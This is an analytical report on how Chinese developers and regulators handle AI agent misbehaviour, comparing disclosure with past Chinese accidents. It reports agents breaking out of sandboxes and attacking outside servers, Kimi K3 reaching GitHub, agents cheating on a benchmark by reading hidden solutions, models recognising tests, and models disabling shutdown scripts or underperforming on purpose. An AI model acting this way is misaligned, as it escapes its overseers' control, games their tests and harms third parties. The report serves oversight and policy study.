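The companies that explain their engineering in the most detail also give the most detailed accounts of misbehaviour. DeepSeek mentions forged requests to explain its access controls, and Xiaomi lists its agents' tricks to show how it stopped them. This evidence is useful but biased, because companies tend to report problems in such papers once they have a solution to present.

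### No known harm to outsiders

Colville adds that no outside evaluator has produced evidence of a Chinese agent breaking through a properly configured sandbox or harming a third party. There is some reason to think this record is accurate. Chinese models have so far been worse at exploiting flaws, which makes them less likely to get through a well-built sandbox. GLM-5.3, for example, completed only about half as many ExploitGym tasks as Anthropic's Mythos 5. Also, no foreign victim has publicly blamed a Chinese developer's agents, although Chinese rules would not prevent one from doing so.

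The case for doubt is stronger. Technical papers are a poor source of evidence about break-ins, because the company chooses what to include and usually writes them to present a new model or system. The public first learned of the attack on Hugging Face from Hugging Face itself, but an attack in China is less likely to become public that way.

Chinese laboratories may also have failed to disclose incidents because nobody has found them in the logs. OpenAI was slow to recognise its own agents' attack. DeepSeek's warning about final answers applies here too, because an agent that stole a solution from another company's server could submit work that looks ordinary.

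Colville also mentions a well-documented decline in public information about emergencies in China under Xi Jinping. This makes official silence less informative than it would be elsewhere. The papers therefore support only the conclusion that Chinese developers have seen the behaviour that precedes a break-in, and that none has publicly reported that a break-in followed.

### Kimi K3 and the British sandbox

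The best-known outside test of a Chinese model took place in August 2026. On 6 August Frontier Security, an American cybersecurity start-up, announced that Kimi K3 had escaped from a testing environment. Press accounts differ on whether the British government's AI Security Institute ran that environment. Business Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model escapes testing sandbox*, which carries a Reuters report, says the institute had "developed" it. Avcioglu (2026), in *Chinese AI model escapes UK government testing sandbox, researchers say*, writes that the institute "operated" it. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) calls it a British government sandbox, which could mean either.

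The accounts are most consistent if Frontier ran the test itself in an environment that the British institute had built. They all attribute the finding to Frontier, and Colville names Frontier as the tester. The test is easy to confuse with a separate assessment of the same model, Kimi K3, by the institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They published that assessment two weeks earlier, on 23 July, as NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It measured skill, including how well the model could turn a known vulnerability into a working attack.

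In the Kimi K3 incident, how the sandbox was configured matters more than who owned it. Moon (2026), in *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment*, writes that the model found loopholes that let it reach the internet. According to Colville, somebody had misconfigured the sandbox so that it allowed connections to a list of selected websites, including GitHub, and Kimi K3 went straight to GitHub. Avcioglu writes that the model did not try to break into any external site.

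"Escaped" is therefore a strong word. The event fits this report's definition of an AI safety incident, because the testers meant the model to work without outside help and it crossed that boundary. But Kimi K3 used a connection that the sandbox permitted, whereas OpenAI's agents broke in. The test shows that Kimi K3 will use an open connection to get around the testers' intended limits, but not whether it would break through a barrier to do so.

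Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, told Bloomberg that Kimi K3 lacked the necessary guardrails even though anyone could download it. The company also warned that hostile users could exploit the lack of guardrails, and that other strong reasoning models with similar access would probably find the same shortcut. The second warning somewhat weakens the case for treating the result as a Chinese problem. Xiaomi's agents did much the same in training, and there are worse cases involving American models.

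Moonshot did not immediately respond to Reuters. Frontier could obtain and test the model without Moonshot's help. An American company can therefore discover and publish how a Chinese model behaves without involving a Chinese company or regulator.

### Other tests by outsiders

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) gives some basis for comparing Chinese and American models, which a single escape does not. The benchmark has 89 tasks, and a folder called "admin" contains the tests and a hidden solution. The researchers counted how often agents cheated by using either. In one setting, GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, cheated in 22 of 88 runs (25.0 per cent) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 14 of 88 (15.9 per cent). When the researchers told the agents not to read the folder, GLM-5.2 still cheated in 4 of 88 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in none.

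In one of the four GLM-5.2 runs, the agent argued that the instructions prohibited reading the files but not running them. An American model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, did something similar when it copied a file out of the forbidden folder under the same instructions.

The comparison slightly favours the American model, but the samples are small. With 88 runs each, gaps of eight and four cheats could easily be due to chance. In another setting the two models tied, at 5 cheats each. A clear prohibition greatly reduced cheating in both models, though it did not eliminate it in GLM-5.2. This result is more reliable than the comparison between models, and it gives developers and users a simple precaution.

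Fangcun AI, a Chinese safety company, tested DeepSeek 4.1, and the state-run newspaper Global Times covered the results. Fangcun found the model substantially safer than earlier DeepSeek models and close or equal to leading closed models in several areas. It also saw the model prioritise finishing a task over following restrictions on how to do it. Fangcun's chief scientist, Dong Yinpeng, said that developers could not rely on training alone to prevent this and also needed to monitor models as they worked.

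The article doesn't specify how often DeepSeek 4.1 ignored its restrictions or what the restrictions were. Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, added that the assessment had not identified problems specific to DeepSeek. He may well be right, since models from every major developer show the same tendency, but the remark was also tactful, given that it concerned the country's most famous AI company and appeared in a state newspaper. The newspaper's decision to report the finding at all is a small sign that Chinese testers can discuss misbehaviour in Chinese models openly, at least in general terms.

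Other tests concern misuse, where the danger comes from a person's request. According to the research group China Media Project, DeepSeek's own technical papers show that users could "jailbreak" its model, or trick it into ignoring its safeguards, up to three times as often as comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI. The group also obtained dangerous recipes from Alibaba's Qwen3-Max with a trick that OpenAI had blocked long before. *AI Safety in China #24*, a newsletter from the consultancy Concordia AI, reports that a Chinese state-affiliated think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

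China assesses every public chatbot before launch, but the assessment focuses on forbidden content. A developer can prepare for it thoroughly and still leave a model with weak defences against a determined hacker.

All such tests are becoming less reliable, because models increasingly recognise them. A research lab in Singapore found that Chinese models had gone from almost no "evaluation awareness" to nearly the American level within a few months, according to the South China Morning Post's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, so a good result is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be. Bad results remain informative. Kimi K3, for example, went to GitHub whether or not it recognised that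 it was being tested.

### How much do Chinese developers publish?

According to press coverage, the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis reported in an October 2026 analysis that it had found published safety test results for only 3.6 per cent, or about 31, of the 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released in recent years.

The figure depends on how models and safety tests are counted. Chinese companies release many models, and if each size and variant counts separately, a company could publish thorough tests of its flagship and still have a very low percentage. A count of safety results could also easily miss DeepSeek's account of its crashed machines, which appears in a paper about computing infrastructure. Models without published results may still have been tested, because the companies and the Cyberspace Administration of China hold many results from the filing procedure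 that nobody else has seen.

There is no well-established American count on the same measure. The nearest comparison is with the risk summaries, usually in system cards, that California's SB 53 requires from large developers. Under that law, the share for the most powerful American models should be close to 100 per cent. That is not comparable with the 3.6 per cent for China, because the American figure covers a few flagship models and the Chinese figure covers hundreds of releases of every kind. A fair comparison would take only the leading model from each company. China's share would probably still be lower, since Colville finds that many Chinese laboratories withhold details of their internal safety tests, but the gap would be much smaller.

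A system card is also a limited source on incidents. The developer writes it around the time of release, and it describes tests that the developer chose. The American break-ins of 2026 became public in other ways.

### What open weights reveal

Many leading Chinese models have open weights, which partly makes up for the lack of published tests. Anyone with enough computing power can download a model and test it on their own machines as often as they like, choosing the tools, sandbox and instructions for each run. The developer can't withdraw access after an embarrassing result. Fangcun's Li told the Global Times that closed models limit outside researchers by preventing them from examining the internal mechanisms. In this respect, the public can learn more about Kimi K3 than about a closed American model.

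The Straits Times describes a danger in the same freedom, which is that people can modify and redistribute an open model with little oversight. If a copy misbehaves on a private server, neither Moonshot nor any Chinese regulator will have logs of it. The developer of a closed model has records of what its customers' agents did, and can check them if it chooses.

Open weights reveal almost nothing about how a model behaved in training. The weights are the numbers left when training ends, and they contain no record of the attempts that produced them. Nobody could have discovered DeepSeek's crashed kernels by downloading a DeepSeek model. The agents responsible were often unfinished versions that the company never released, working on computers that only its staff could see. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* notes that Moonshot published the model's weights, its code and the software behind its training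 sandboxes, but not the training data. Outsiders can therefore study the finished model and much of the software around it, but they cannot repeat the training.

This gap matters because the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were also in an internal test. If a Chinese developer's agents did the same during training, outsiders with the final weights could show that the model was capable of it, and perhaps inclined to do it, but not that it had happened.

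### Insiders

The remaining source of information is the developers' staff. Colville reports that many Chinese laboratories have no whistleblower policy, though he does not name those that do. An engineer who reported a break-in to the Chinese regulator's hotline would lack the protection from retaliation that California gives certain safety staff, and calling the hotline would not inform the public.

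Insiders revealed none of the cases that Lemieux and Abouzeid collected, so American whistleblower rules don't explain why more is known about American incidents. The rules are useful as a backup when the developer stays quiet and the victim never finds out. In China, outsiders know the least about cases of this kind.

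## How have earlier accidents changed Chinese rules?

No AI agent has caused a publicly known disaster in China, so the best guide to how the state would respond is how it has handled other technology that failed or looked dangerous. In the three cases below (a train collision in 2011, a car crash in 2025 and the sudden popularity of an AI agent in 2026), officials acted within days or weeks. They usually imposed limits on a whole industry or much of the public sector, but what they told the public varied much more.

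### The Wenzhou train collision

On 23 July 2011, a high-speed train ran into the back of another near Wenzhou in eastern China. Four carriages fell off a viaduct and 40 people died. Lightning had damaged trackside signalling equipment, which should have failed safely but instead showed controllers that the section of track where the first train was standing was empty. According to Railway Gazette, investigators found "serious design flaws" in the signalling and control equipment, along with sloppy management.

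Passengers were the first to report the crash, posting on Weibo, a Chinese microblogging service, nearly an hour before the state news agency Xinhua reported it, according to an article published by the Hong Kong broadcaster RTHK. The next morning the Party's *People's Daily* led with the promotion of six generals, while almost every commercial newspaper put the crash on its front page. *Weibo Communication and the Epistemic Authority of Chinese Journalism* (Tong, 2013) compared Weibo posts with coverage in two mainland newspapers and found that the first facts and questions appeared on Weibo, although the newspapers still gave the fullest explanations.

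Within two days, propaganda officials were trying to control the coverage. In leaked directives translated by China Media Project, they told the media to follow the railways ministry's information, keep reporters away from the scene and not look into the causes. They also asked for moving stories, such as people donating blood. At the ministry's press conference, journalists shouted at the spokesman when he called it a miracle that rescuers had found a small girl alive after officials ended the search. Workers had already broken up some of the carriages and buried them near the track.

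Many editors ignored the directives. The authorities repeated the ban on 29 July, and many earlier articles then disappeared from the internet, according to the press freedom group CPJ (2011). The Beijing newspaper *Economic Observer* published an eight-page special report anyway. On 2 August, the State Council, China's cabinet, told officials to disclose matters of public interest promptly and objectively. AsiaNews' *Wenzhou disaster* (2011) reported that censorship of the crash continued.

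The government responded quickly. Premier Wen Jiabao chaired a cabinet meeting on the crash on 27 July, and the State Council Work Safety Commission (2011) then issued a notice ordering provinces, ministries and state companies to tighten safety in every industry. The government also dismissed three senior railway officials in Shanghai, stopped approving new high-speed lines and reduced train speeds.

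A full account took much longer. The government missed its own legal deadline of 20 November and offered little explanation, which drew criticism even from state media, according to an Associated Press story carried by Fox News (2015). It published the findings on 28 December. *Has the Wenzhou Train Crash Derailed China's High-Speed Railway Plan?* (Yang and Cao, 2012) describes a 50-page report with technical diagrams, names and penalties. Investigators held 54 officials responsible. Propaganda officials had told the press to rely on the railways ministry. Shine's *54 officials punished for deadly bullet train crash* noted that investigators criticised the ministry for failing to release information in time.

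The largest lasting change came in March 2013, when the government abolished the railways ministry, which had both run and regulated the railways. *Railway Sector in China* (Yu, 2013) explains that a new State Railway Administration took over regulation and a new state company took over the commercial business. This removed a conflict of interest, but the crash was only one reason for the change. The government was merging ministries more widely at the time, and South China Morning Post's *China to dismantle scandal-plagued railways ministry* also describes widespread allegations of corruption. The former minister, Liu Zhijun, had lost his post five months before the crash.

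Some smaller changes also followed the Wenzhou train crash. In November 2012 the cabinet repealed an article that limited compensation for rail passengers killed or injured in accidents, according to Huanqiu. The Railway Safety Regulations, in force since January 2014, require regulators and rail companies to prepare emergency plans and hold drills. The timing suggests a link to the crash, but neither change can be confidently attributed to it.

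The government dissolved the railway ministry 20 months after the crash, a larger change than observers had expected. Jamestown Foundation's *Troubled Railway Ministry Casts Doubt on Beijing’s Commitment to Reform*, written within weeks of the crash, complained of "business as usual" because the ministry was still intact. Yang and Cao were right, though, that the government would keep its plan for a national high-speed network.

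### The Xiaomi SU7 crash

On 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 electric car crashed on a Chinese motorway, killing three people. Xiaomi, a phone maker that also develops the MiMo AI models, had equipped the car with a "Level 2" driver-assistance system, which can steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible. According to preliminary findings reported by Zhang (2025) in TMTPost, the driver took over from the system only seconds before the car hit a cement pole at 97 km/h and caught fire.

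News of the crash spread on social media, and on 1 April Xiaomi published a timeline based on data from the car. Its response was quick and much more informative than the railways ministry's in 2011. But Xiaomi was describing its own product's performance, using data that outsiders did not have. Customers were not reassured, and orders for the SU7 fell by 55 per cent in April compared with March, according to Fortune's *Xiaomi EV sales fall after deadly crash, false advertising claims* (2025), although complaints about one version's marketing also contributed.

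Officials said much less in public than they told the industry. The South China Morning Post reported that MIIT, the industry ministry, summoned representatives of 60 companies in April. The ministry confirmed the meeting in a brief statement. The report of a ban on testing unfinished driving software on customers' cars came from the media, according to *China bans public beta testing of automated driving systems* (2025), an article by the European road safety organisation ETSC.

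Caixin Global (2025) reports that the limits required carmakers to stop using terms such as "autonomous driving" for Level 2 systems, test software updates rigorously and seek government approval for them. The advertising rule is sensible because a driver who believes the car drives itself is less likely to watch the road. The ministry did not need to decide who was at fault in the crash before imposing the limits, and Zhang noted in mid-April that nobody had officially blamed Xiaomi.

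The Xiaomi SU7 crash probably helped MIIT enforce and extend a policy it had already chosen. On 25 February, more than a month before the crash, MIIT and the market regulator issued a notice about driver assistance, recalls and software updates, according to CMS's *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission*. By July, regulators were finalising stricter safety rules for driver assistance, according to OECD's *Fatal Xiaomi SU7 Crash Prompts China to Tighten Assisted-Driving AI Regulations* (2025).

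There is better evidence that an accident led to new rules on door handles. Bloomberg's *Xiaomi Driver Death Fuels China Push For New EV Door Design* (2025) reports that regulators began drafting requirements for door handles after the March crash. In October another SU7 caught fire after a collision, and bystanders could not open its doors to save the driver. MIIT issued the final standard in early 2026, which applies to new models from 2027.

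### The same kind of crash in the United States

The public learns more about crashes involving similar systems in the United States. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or Level 2 assistance. It publishes the data, though companies can ask it to withhold some details. The order covers crashes in which the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, so it would cover a fatal crash like the SU7's even though the driver had taken over.

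The database lets a journalist or rival engineer find out that a crash happened and which company made the car. It doesn't show how safe each system is, because it doesn't give the distance each company's cars have driven with the system on. China doesn't seem to publish anything comparable, so people there depend on witnesses, companies and whatever the authorities choose to release.

American companies have still withheld facts. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA.

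Losing its driverless permits hurt Cruise far more than the fines did. California suspended the permits 22 days after the crash. In 2024 the company agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. It also admitted submitting a false report and agreed with federal prosecutors to pay another $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service that December.

This openness comes from a rule about cars and does not extend to AI in general. An American carmaker must report a crash that puts one person in hospital, and the public can see an entry about the crash. But California's AI reporting law did not require a report when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. If the United States had a similar rule for AI agents, the public would hear of many more incidents from an official source.

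### The OpenClaw craze

OpenClaw is a free, open-source AI agent by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger. In early 2026 it became so popular in China that people queued to have it installed on their laptops. *Raise a lobster* (Gordon, 2026) takes its title from the popular phrase for running the agent. OpenClaw's extensive access to a user's computer lets it do useful office work, but anyone who hijacks it gains the same access.

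Chinese authorities were responding to the risks they could see in OpenClaw and the number of people installing it, rather than to any single accident. A state cybersecurity team for industry issued the first warning on 5 February, according to *China’s OpenClaw AI Boom Turns Into a Security Crackdown* by NTD, an American outlet very hostile to the Chinese government. The team warned that attackers could use a badly configured OpenClaw to take over systems or extract sensitive information.

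Several agencies publicised the danger from the AI agent OpenClaw. Heise's *AI bot hype in China* reported that CNCERT, the national computer emergency centre, posted a warning on WeChat. MIIT's vulnerability database published security guidelines and the central bank warned about AI in finance, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*. On 17 March the Ministry of State Security published a safety manual for users. MLex's *China warns users of risks from 'OpenClaw' AI agent, urges tighter controls* (2026) lists malicious plugins and excessive permissions among the weaknesses the manual covered.

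The restrictions themselves were less public. In March, government agencies and state companies, including the largest banks, received notices warning them not to install OpenClaw on office devices. The notices became known through people familiar with them who spoke anonymously for Bloomberg's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026). Some organisations also had to report existing installations to their superiors for security checks and possible removal. According to ThePrint's *China restricts govt use of OpenClaw AI apps over security concerns*, the ban covered some employees' personal phones.

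Those checks could have shown how often OpenClaw leaked files or ignored its users' instructions. Under the notices, the results went up the hierarchy, where they could help officials decide what to restrict but could not help private companies running the same software.

It is unclear whether the craze produced any lasting rule. It may have sped up the May 2026 guidelines on AI agents, but the government was already promoting agents and had reason to write guidelines anyway. The Korea Times calls the frenzy "short-lived", so the pressure for a dedicated rule may have faded too.

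### Does China act faster and tell less?

The three Chinese cases and the Cruise crash give mixed evidence for the common view that, once China's leadership acts, the state responds faster and more forcefully than the United States, while outsiders learn less.

| Case | Time to broad official action | Who had to change | What officials published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wenzhou, 2011 | Four days to the cabinet's meeting | The railways, then other industries | A 50-page report after five months |
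| Xiaomi SU7, 2025 | Less than three weeks | About 60 companies | A brief statement about the April meeting |
| OpenClaw, 2026 | About five weeks from the first warning | State agencies, state companies and banks | Warnings and safety advice |
| Cruise, 2023 | 22 days | One company | Details of the suspension and penalties |

California suspended Cruise about as quickly as MIIT acted after the SU7 crash, so it is doubtful that China responds faster. The responses differed more clearly in how many organisations had to change. California penalised the company that had the crash, whereas MIIT summoned 60 companies, most of which had nothing to do with the SU7 crash. MIIT's forceful response may prevent similar crashes, but it also burdens careful companies before anyone has established what went wrong.

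The part about leadership is hard to test. China's most senior leaders visibly took charge only after Wenzhou. Ministries and agencies handled the other two cases quickly, without any known order from the top. Their existing powers seem to have been enough for an advertising ban or a notice to banks. Abolishing a ministry needed a decision by the leadership and took 20 months.

Wenzhou is a partial exception on information. The public eventually received a detailed report naming people at fault, which is more than it would get from a confidential system of incident reports. Pressure from Weibo users and disobedient editors probably helped. Liu's (2016) study of the online reaction, published in *The Chinese Public Administration Review*, found that the government made concessions by replacing officials and explaining the course of the accident, but also exerted control by telling the media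 to use official information and introducing real-name registration online. Real-name registration gives people more reason to keep quiet after the next accident.

Some Chinese scholars want more openness. Zhang Tao, of Henan University, argues in a 2019 study of the Wenzhou crash that scattered and unclear information feeds rumours, hampers rescue work and weakens investigations. He recommends an open system in which people could report accidents anonymously and the government would release information on its own initiative. The proposal resembles NASA's scheme for American pilots, although Zhang puts more emphasis on informing the public.

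The Wenzhou case may also be too old to show what officials would publish today. The RTHK article describes how coverage of rail disasters became more open over decades, though unevenly. The *People's Daily* printed nothing about a collision that killed 106 people in 1978. In 1988, it reported a derailment the day after it killed 90 people, and soon afterwards put the railways minister's resignation on its front page. When a collision killed 72 people in 2008, newspapers promptly asked about the cause.

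All these accidents happened before Xi Jinping became Party leader in late 2012. Colville writes that public information about emergencies has declined under Xi. He calls the decline well documented but gives no figures. The crash of a China Eastern airliner in March 2022, which killed 132 people, is consistent with his claim, though one slow investigation can't establish a national trend. Three years after the crash, the aviation regulator had still not published a final report, whereas the Wenzhou report took five months.

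Three cases could not prove the theory even if they all supported it. They are well known partly because they drew a strong public or official reaction. An accident that officials kept secret would not be on the list, so the sample probably overstates how often the state acts and how much it discloses. The cases also come from different periods and involve very different amounts of harm, so they are better evidence of how Chinese officials can respond than of their usual response.

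### From trains and cars to AI agents

The Wenzhou crash and the SU7 fire had witnesses, but when an AI agent breaks into another company's servers, the only evidence may be in logs that the developer and the victim control. Without witnesses to post the first account, there is little public anger to force an explanation.

Regulators also have fewer ways to withdraw a dangerous AI model than a dangerous train or car. After the Wenzhou train crash, the authorities recalled 54 trains on another line for repairs, and MIIT can refuse to approve an update to a car's software. Nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. With OpenClaw, which anyone could copy, the authorities concentrated on workplaces they controlled.

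The effect of a serious AI incident would therefore depend heavily on what outsiders could see. If an agent cut off a city's electricity, the government would probably respond as it did after Wenzhou, by limiting news coverage early, issuing new orders to the whole industry within weeks and punishing named managers or officials. A detailed public explanation might follow months later, or not at all. If an agent broke into a cloud company and only engineers noticed, officials could deal with the companies involved privately. The case might still become public, as MIIT's penalty against Alibaba Cloud over Log4j did, but officials would face much less pressure to explain what happened.

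After either kind of incident, China would be much more likely to write new rules on how companies test and sell AI agents than to retreat from its plan to put them in most of the economy. The government continued to build high-speed railways after a train collision killed 40 people, and it regulated driver assistance without banning it after the SU7 crash.

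## What has Beijing done since the incidents of summer 2026?

Chinese officials responded to the break-ins by American AI agents with public warnings, a third version of their voluntary safety framework and promises of legislation. None of these steps has yet placed a new legal duty on developers. A compulsory standard for AI agents would do so, but it is still being drafted.

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What they did | New duty for developers? |
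|---|---|---|---|
| 31 July | NDRC, the economic planning agency | Promised faster work on an AI law | No |
| 1 September | CAC | Warned of models that leave sandboxes and attack outside systems | No |
| 13 September | Minister of State Security | Called for a supervision platform and faster laws | No |
| 14 September | TC260 | Published AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | No, but regulators may use it as a benchmark |
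| By mid-September | Standards drafters | Began a compulsory standard on agent safety | Yes, once it takes effect |
| 3 November | NDRC | Called on companies to disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities | Probably not |
| Late November | National Data Administration | Published draft data rules for AI companies | Not while they are a draft |

### The September warnings

On 1 September Wang Lihong, deputy head of CAC's Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau, listed five AI risks at a press conference for China's annual cybersecurity week. Wang said that several technology giants had recently revealed, one after another, that their models had gone out of control, and that agents had bypassed sandboxes during safety tests and attacked real production systems. Wang therefore called for great vigilance against the risk of "extreme loss of control". Most of the Chinese text of these remarks is in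 太原新闻网's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026), a local news site's copy of the state broadcaster's report.

This went further than TC260's frameworks of 2024 and 2025, which described loss of control mainly as a future possibility, because Wang Lihong was describing events that had already happened. The passage named no company or country. It fits OpenAI and Anthropic best, but part of it would also fit Kimi K3, which had reached the internet from a sandbox in August without attacking anyone.

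Wang Lihong accused some countries of producing misleading test reports on AI models to discredit other countries' technology, according to Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack*. Wang did not identify any report, but foreign testers had published two sets of findings on Kimi K3 in the previous six weeks. Such an accusation from a regulator gives Chinese companies an easy reason to ignore foreign tests.

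The state security minister, Chen Yixin, published an article on 13 September in a magazine run by CAC. HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* lists the six risks he identifies: political subversion, cyberattacks, espionage and leaks, technological monopoly, strain on social governance, and changes in warfare. The list does not include AI that escapes human control. Chen names Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber and worries that such models make attacks on China cheaper and easier, whereas Wang Lihong had warned about agents that attack without being told to.

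Chen's proposals would mainly give the state more information. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that he wants stronger security reviews, a platform to monitor AI risks and issue early warnings, and faster work on laws covering AI research, development and use. etnet's *國家安全部部長撰文談AI發展六大風險挑戰，促建立並完善安監平台* (2026) adds that he wants the authorities to publish regular guides to preventing risks. The guides might resemble his ministry's March manual on OpenClaw, and would not necessarily disclose particular incidents.

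### What is new in Framework 3.0

TC260 published the new framework the next day, at the opening of cybersecurity week in Jinan. 新京报's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that CAC guided the work and that CAC's data and technology centre took part, along with research institutes and companies. Both earlier versions also came out in September, so TC260 would probably have published this one even without the incidents, though they did affect what the drafters wrote.

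The new framework puts much more emphasis on agents. In OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentator says the biggest structural change is that agents and "embodied" AI, such as robots, now have their own categories of risk. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists four kinds of problem with agents: misused identities and permissions, faulty reasoning and planning, compromised tools, and corrupted or stolen memory.

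Under threats to cybersecurity, the drafters also describe an agent that breaks a rule to complete a legitimate task, forms the intention to attack on its own and then carries out the attack. This is a good description of what happened at Hugging Face. The drafters say such behavior could, in severe cases, cause large-scale incidents without warning.

An appendix on managing agents fills 14 of the English version's 82 pages. According to OhmyNews, it says each agent should have a unique identity and only the permissions it needs, and a person should approve high-risk operations. When a company retires an agent, it should revoke the agent's credentials and stop any processes still running. Narrow permissions would probably help most against an agent like OpenAI's, because they limit what it can do even if it ignores its instructions, whereas an approval step works only if the agent can't bypass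 it.

TC260's Framework 3.0 is also more direct than 2.0 about the speed of AI progress. Framework 2.0 raised the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. The preface to 3.0 says AI has already shown a "self-accelerating" tendency, in which models optimise themselves and improve recursively. It calls for "attention and vigilance" over whether this process will outrun people's ability to foresee and control it.

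In Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*, Dong Yinpeng of Fangcun AI says that if AI takes a growing part in developing its successors, supervision may have to cover the development process as well as the finished product. That would be a big change in China, where the filing procedure applies only once a service is about to reach the public.

TC260 also added a box on "unexpected autonomous behaviour". Citing industry reports, it describes models that kept working after being ordered to shut down, in some cases by changing or disabling the shutdown script. Other models recognised that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. The box also mentions models that broke out of isolation and entered real outside systems to improve their test scores. TC260 does not name the models or their developers.

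These examples cast doubt on the "one-click control" that TC260 suggested in Framework 2.0, because a switch is of little use if the system can disable it. The drafters acknowledge that such behaviour makes it harder to interrupt AI and to trust safety tests. The box is evidence that Chinese officials take resistance to shutdown seriously, but it adds no new evidence that models resist, because the drafters rely on other people's reports.

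### Is any of it compulsory?

Wen Yuheng, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, says in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that Framework 3.0 is not mandatory, but that regulators may use it as a benchmark when they oversee companies. He also expects companies that adopt it to win more trust from users.

As a benchmark, Framework 3.0 can still matter in a legal dispute. Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*, an analysis of China's May 2026 guidelines on agents, argues that a company could be found to have neglected its security obligations if it gave an agent excessive permissions or set up no approval process. A regulator or court can use Framework 3.0 as a description of what a careful company would have done, so a developer that ignored it and then had an incident would be in a weaker position, even though ignoring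 it was legal.

SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* shows that the 2025 version of the framework had already introduced principles for grading risks, although OhmyNews lists five grades of risk among the new additions. TC260 now has to turn such principles into standards that companies can apply.

China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for AI agent safety, according to a Reuters report relayed by Outlook India. Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, told Reuters that it would be the first of its kind in the world. Companies would have to comply with it, unlike China's existing standard on agents' identities, GB/Z 185-2026, which is technical guidance, as the "Z" indicates.

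It is too early to know what effect this standard will have. The summer's incidents may have prompted it, or work may have started earlier, since the government was already writing guidelines on agents in the spring. The most important choice will be its scope. If it covers only agents that customers use, it will not apply to internal tests like the one in which OpenAI's agents escaped. If it also covers development, a Chinese laboratory could for the first time have a specific legal duty to keep an unreleased agent inside its sandbox. The laboratory would have to report an escape to the authorities only if the standard also included a reporting rule.

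### Who checks the companies?

According to Outlook India, China relies on obligations on developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing. It has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, which Anthropic has advocated.

In *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster's 央视新闻, Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies says the approach under Framework 3.0 combines company self-assessment, third-party verification of that assessment, and reviews and spot checks by regulators. Li also wants testing to continue throughout a system's life and to change as the technology changes.

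This gives outsiders a role, but a smaller one than a resident monitor would have. A monitor with daily access might have noticed in May that OpenAI's agents were using an unauthorised message board. A verifier who arrives later to check a company's own assessment sees mostly what the company chose to examine. The verifier's independence also depends on who selects and pays them, and Li did not say who would do so or whether the public would see the results.

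The testers may not be ready. In the same report Wang Zhiwei, who heads a division of CAC's data and technology centre, said regular professional testing was urgently needed in three areas: contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components, and the strength of models' safety guardrails. The third is especially relevant to misbehaving agents. Wang, who was involved in the framework, was in effect admitting that China does not yet routinely test whether guardrails work.

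Research ethics review is another possible check. According to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, draft rules from August 2025 would require a second review by outside experts for certain AI projects, including some on highly autonomous decision-making. This review could happen during research, before there is a product to register, and few other Chinese proposals call for outside scrutiny at that stage.

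Tang Ning, of an alliance of Chinese cybersecurity companies, told the broadcaster that industry bodies could also pass incident notices to security firms and the organisations that use their products. That would spread warnings further than a confidential report to CAC, but the public still wouldn't receive them.

### What did the NDRC ask companies to disclose?

The strongest sign of a possible change in China's disclosure norms came on 3 November. At a press conference in Beijing, Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of the NDRC's innovation department, reportedly called on AI companies to disclose their safety problems. If he meant public disclosure, the call went beyond the 2025 incident reporting rules.

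The closest published Chinese wording is in *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026), an article on 凤凰网, the news site of the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix. It says developers and operators "need to strengthen risk management and proactively disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities" ("需加强风险管理，主动披露安全风险、事件和漏洞").

These may not be Wang Ruomeng's exact words. Phoenix printed the sentence without quotation marks, in an article based partly on Bloomberg's coverage, so it could be an English paraphrase translated back into Chinese. In its report on the briefing, the Korean broadcaster SBS says companies must make the information public, and Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn*, from Vietnam, also describes open disclosure. Neither settles the question, because all three accounts may go back to one English report. SBS credits Bloomberg for part of its story, and the Vietnamese account covers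 nearly the same points.

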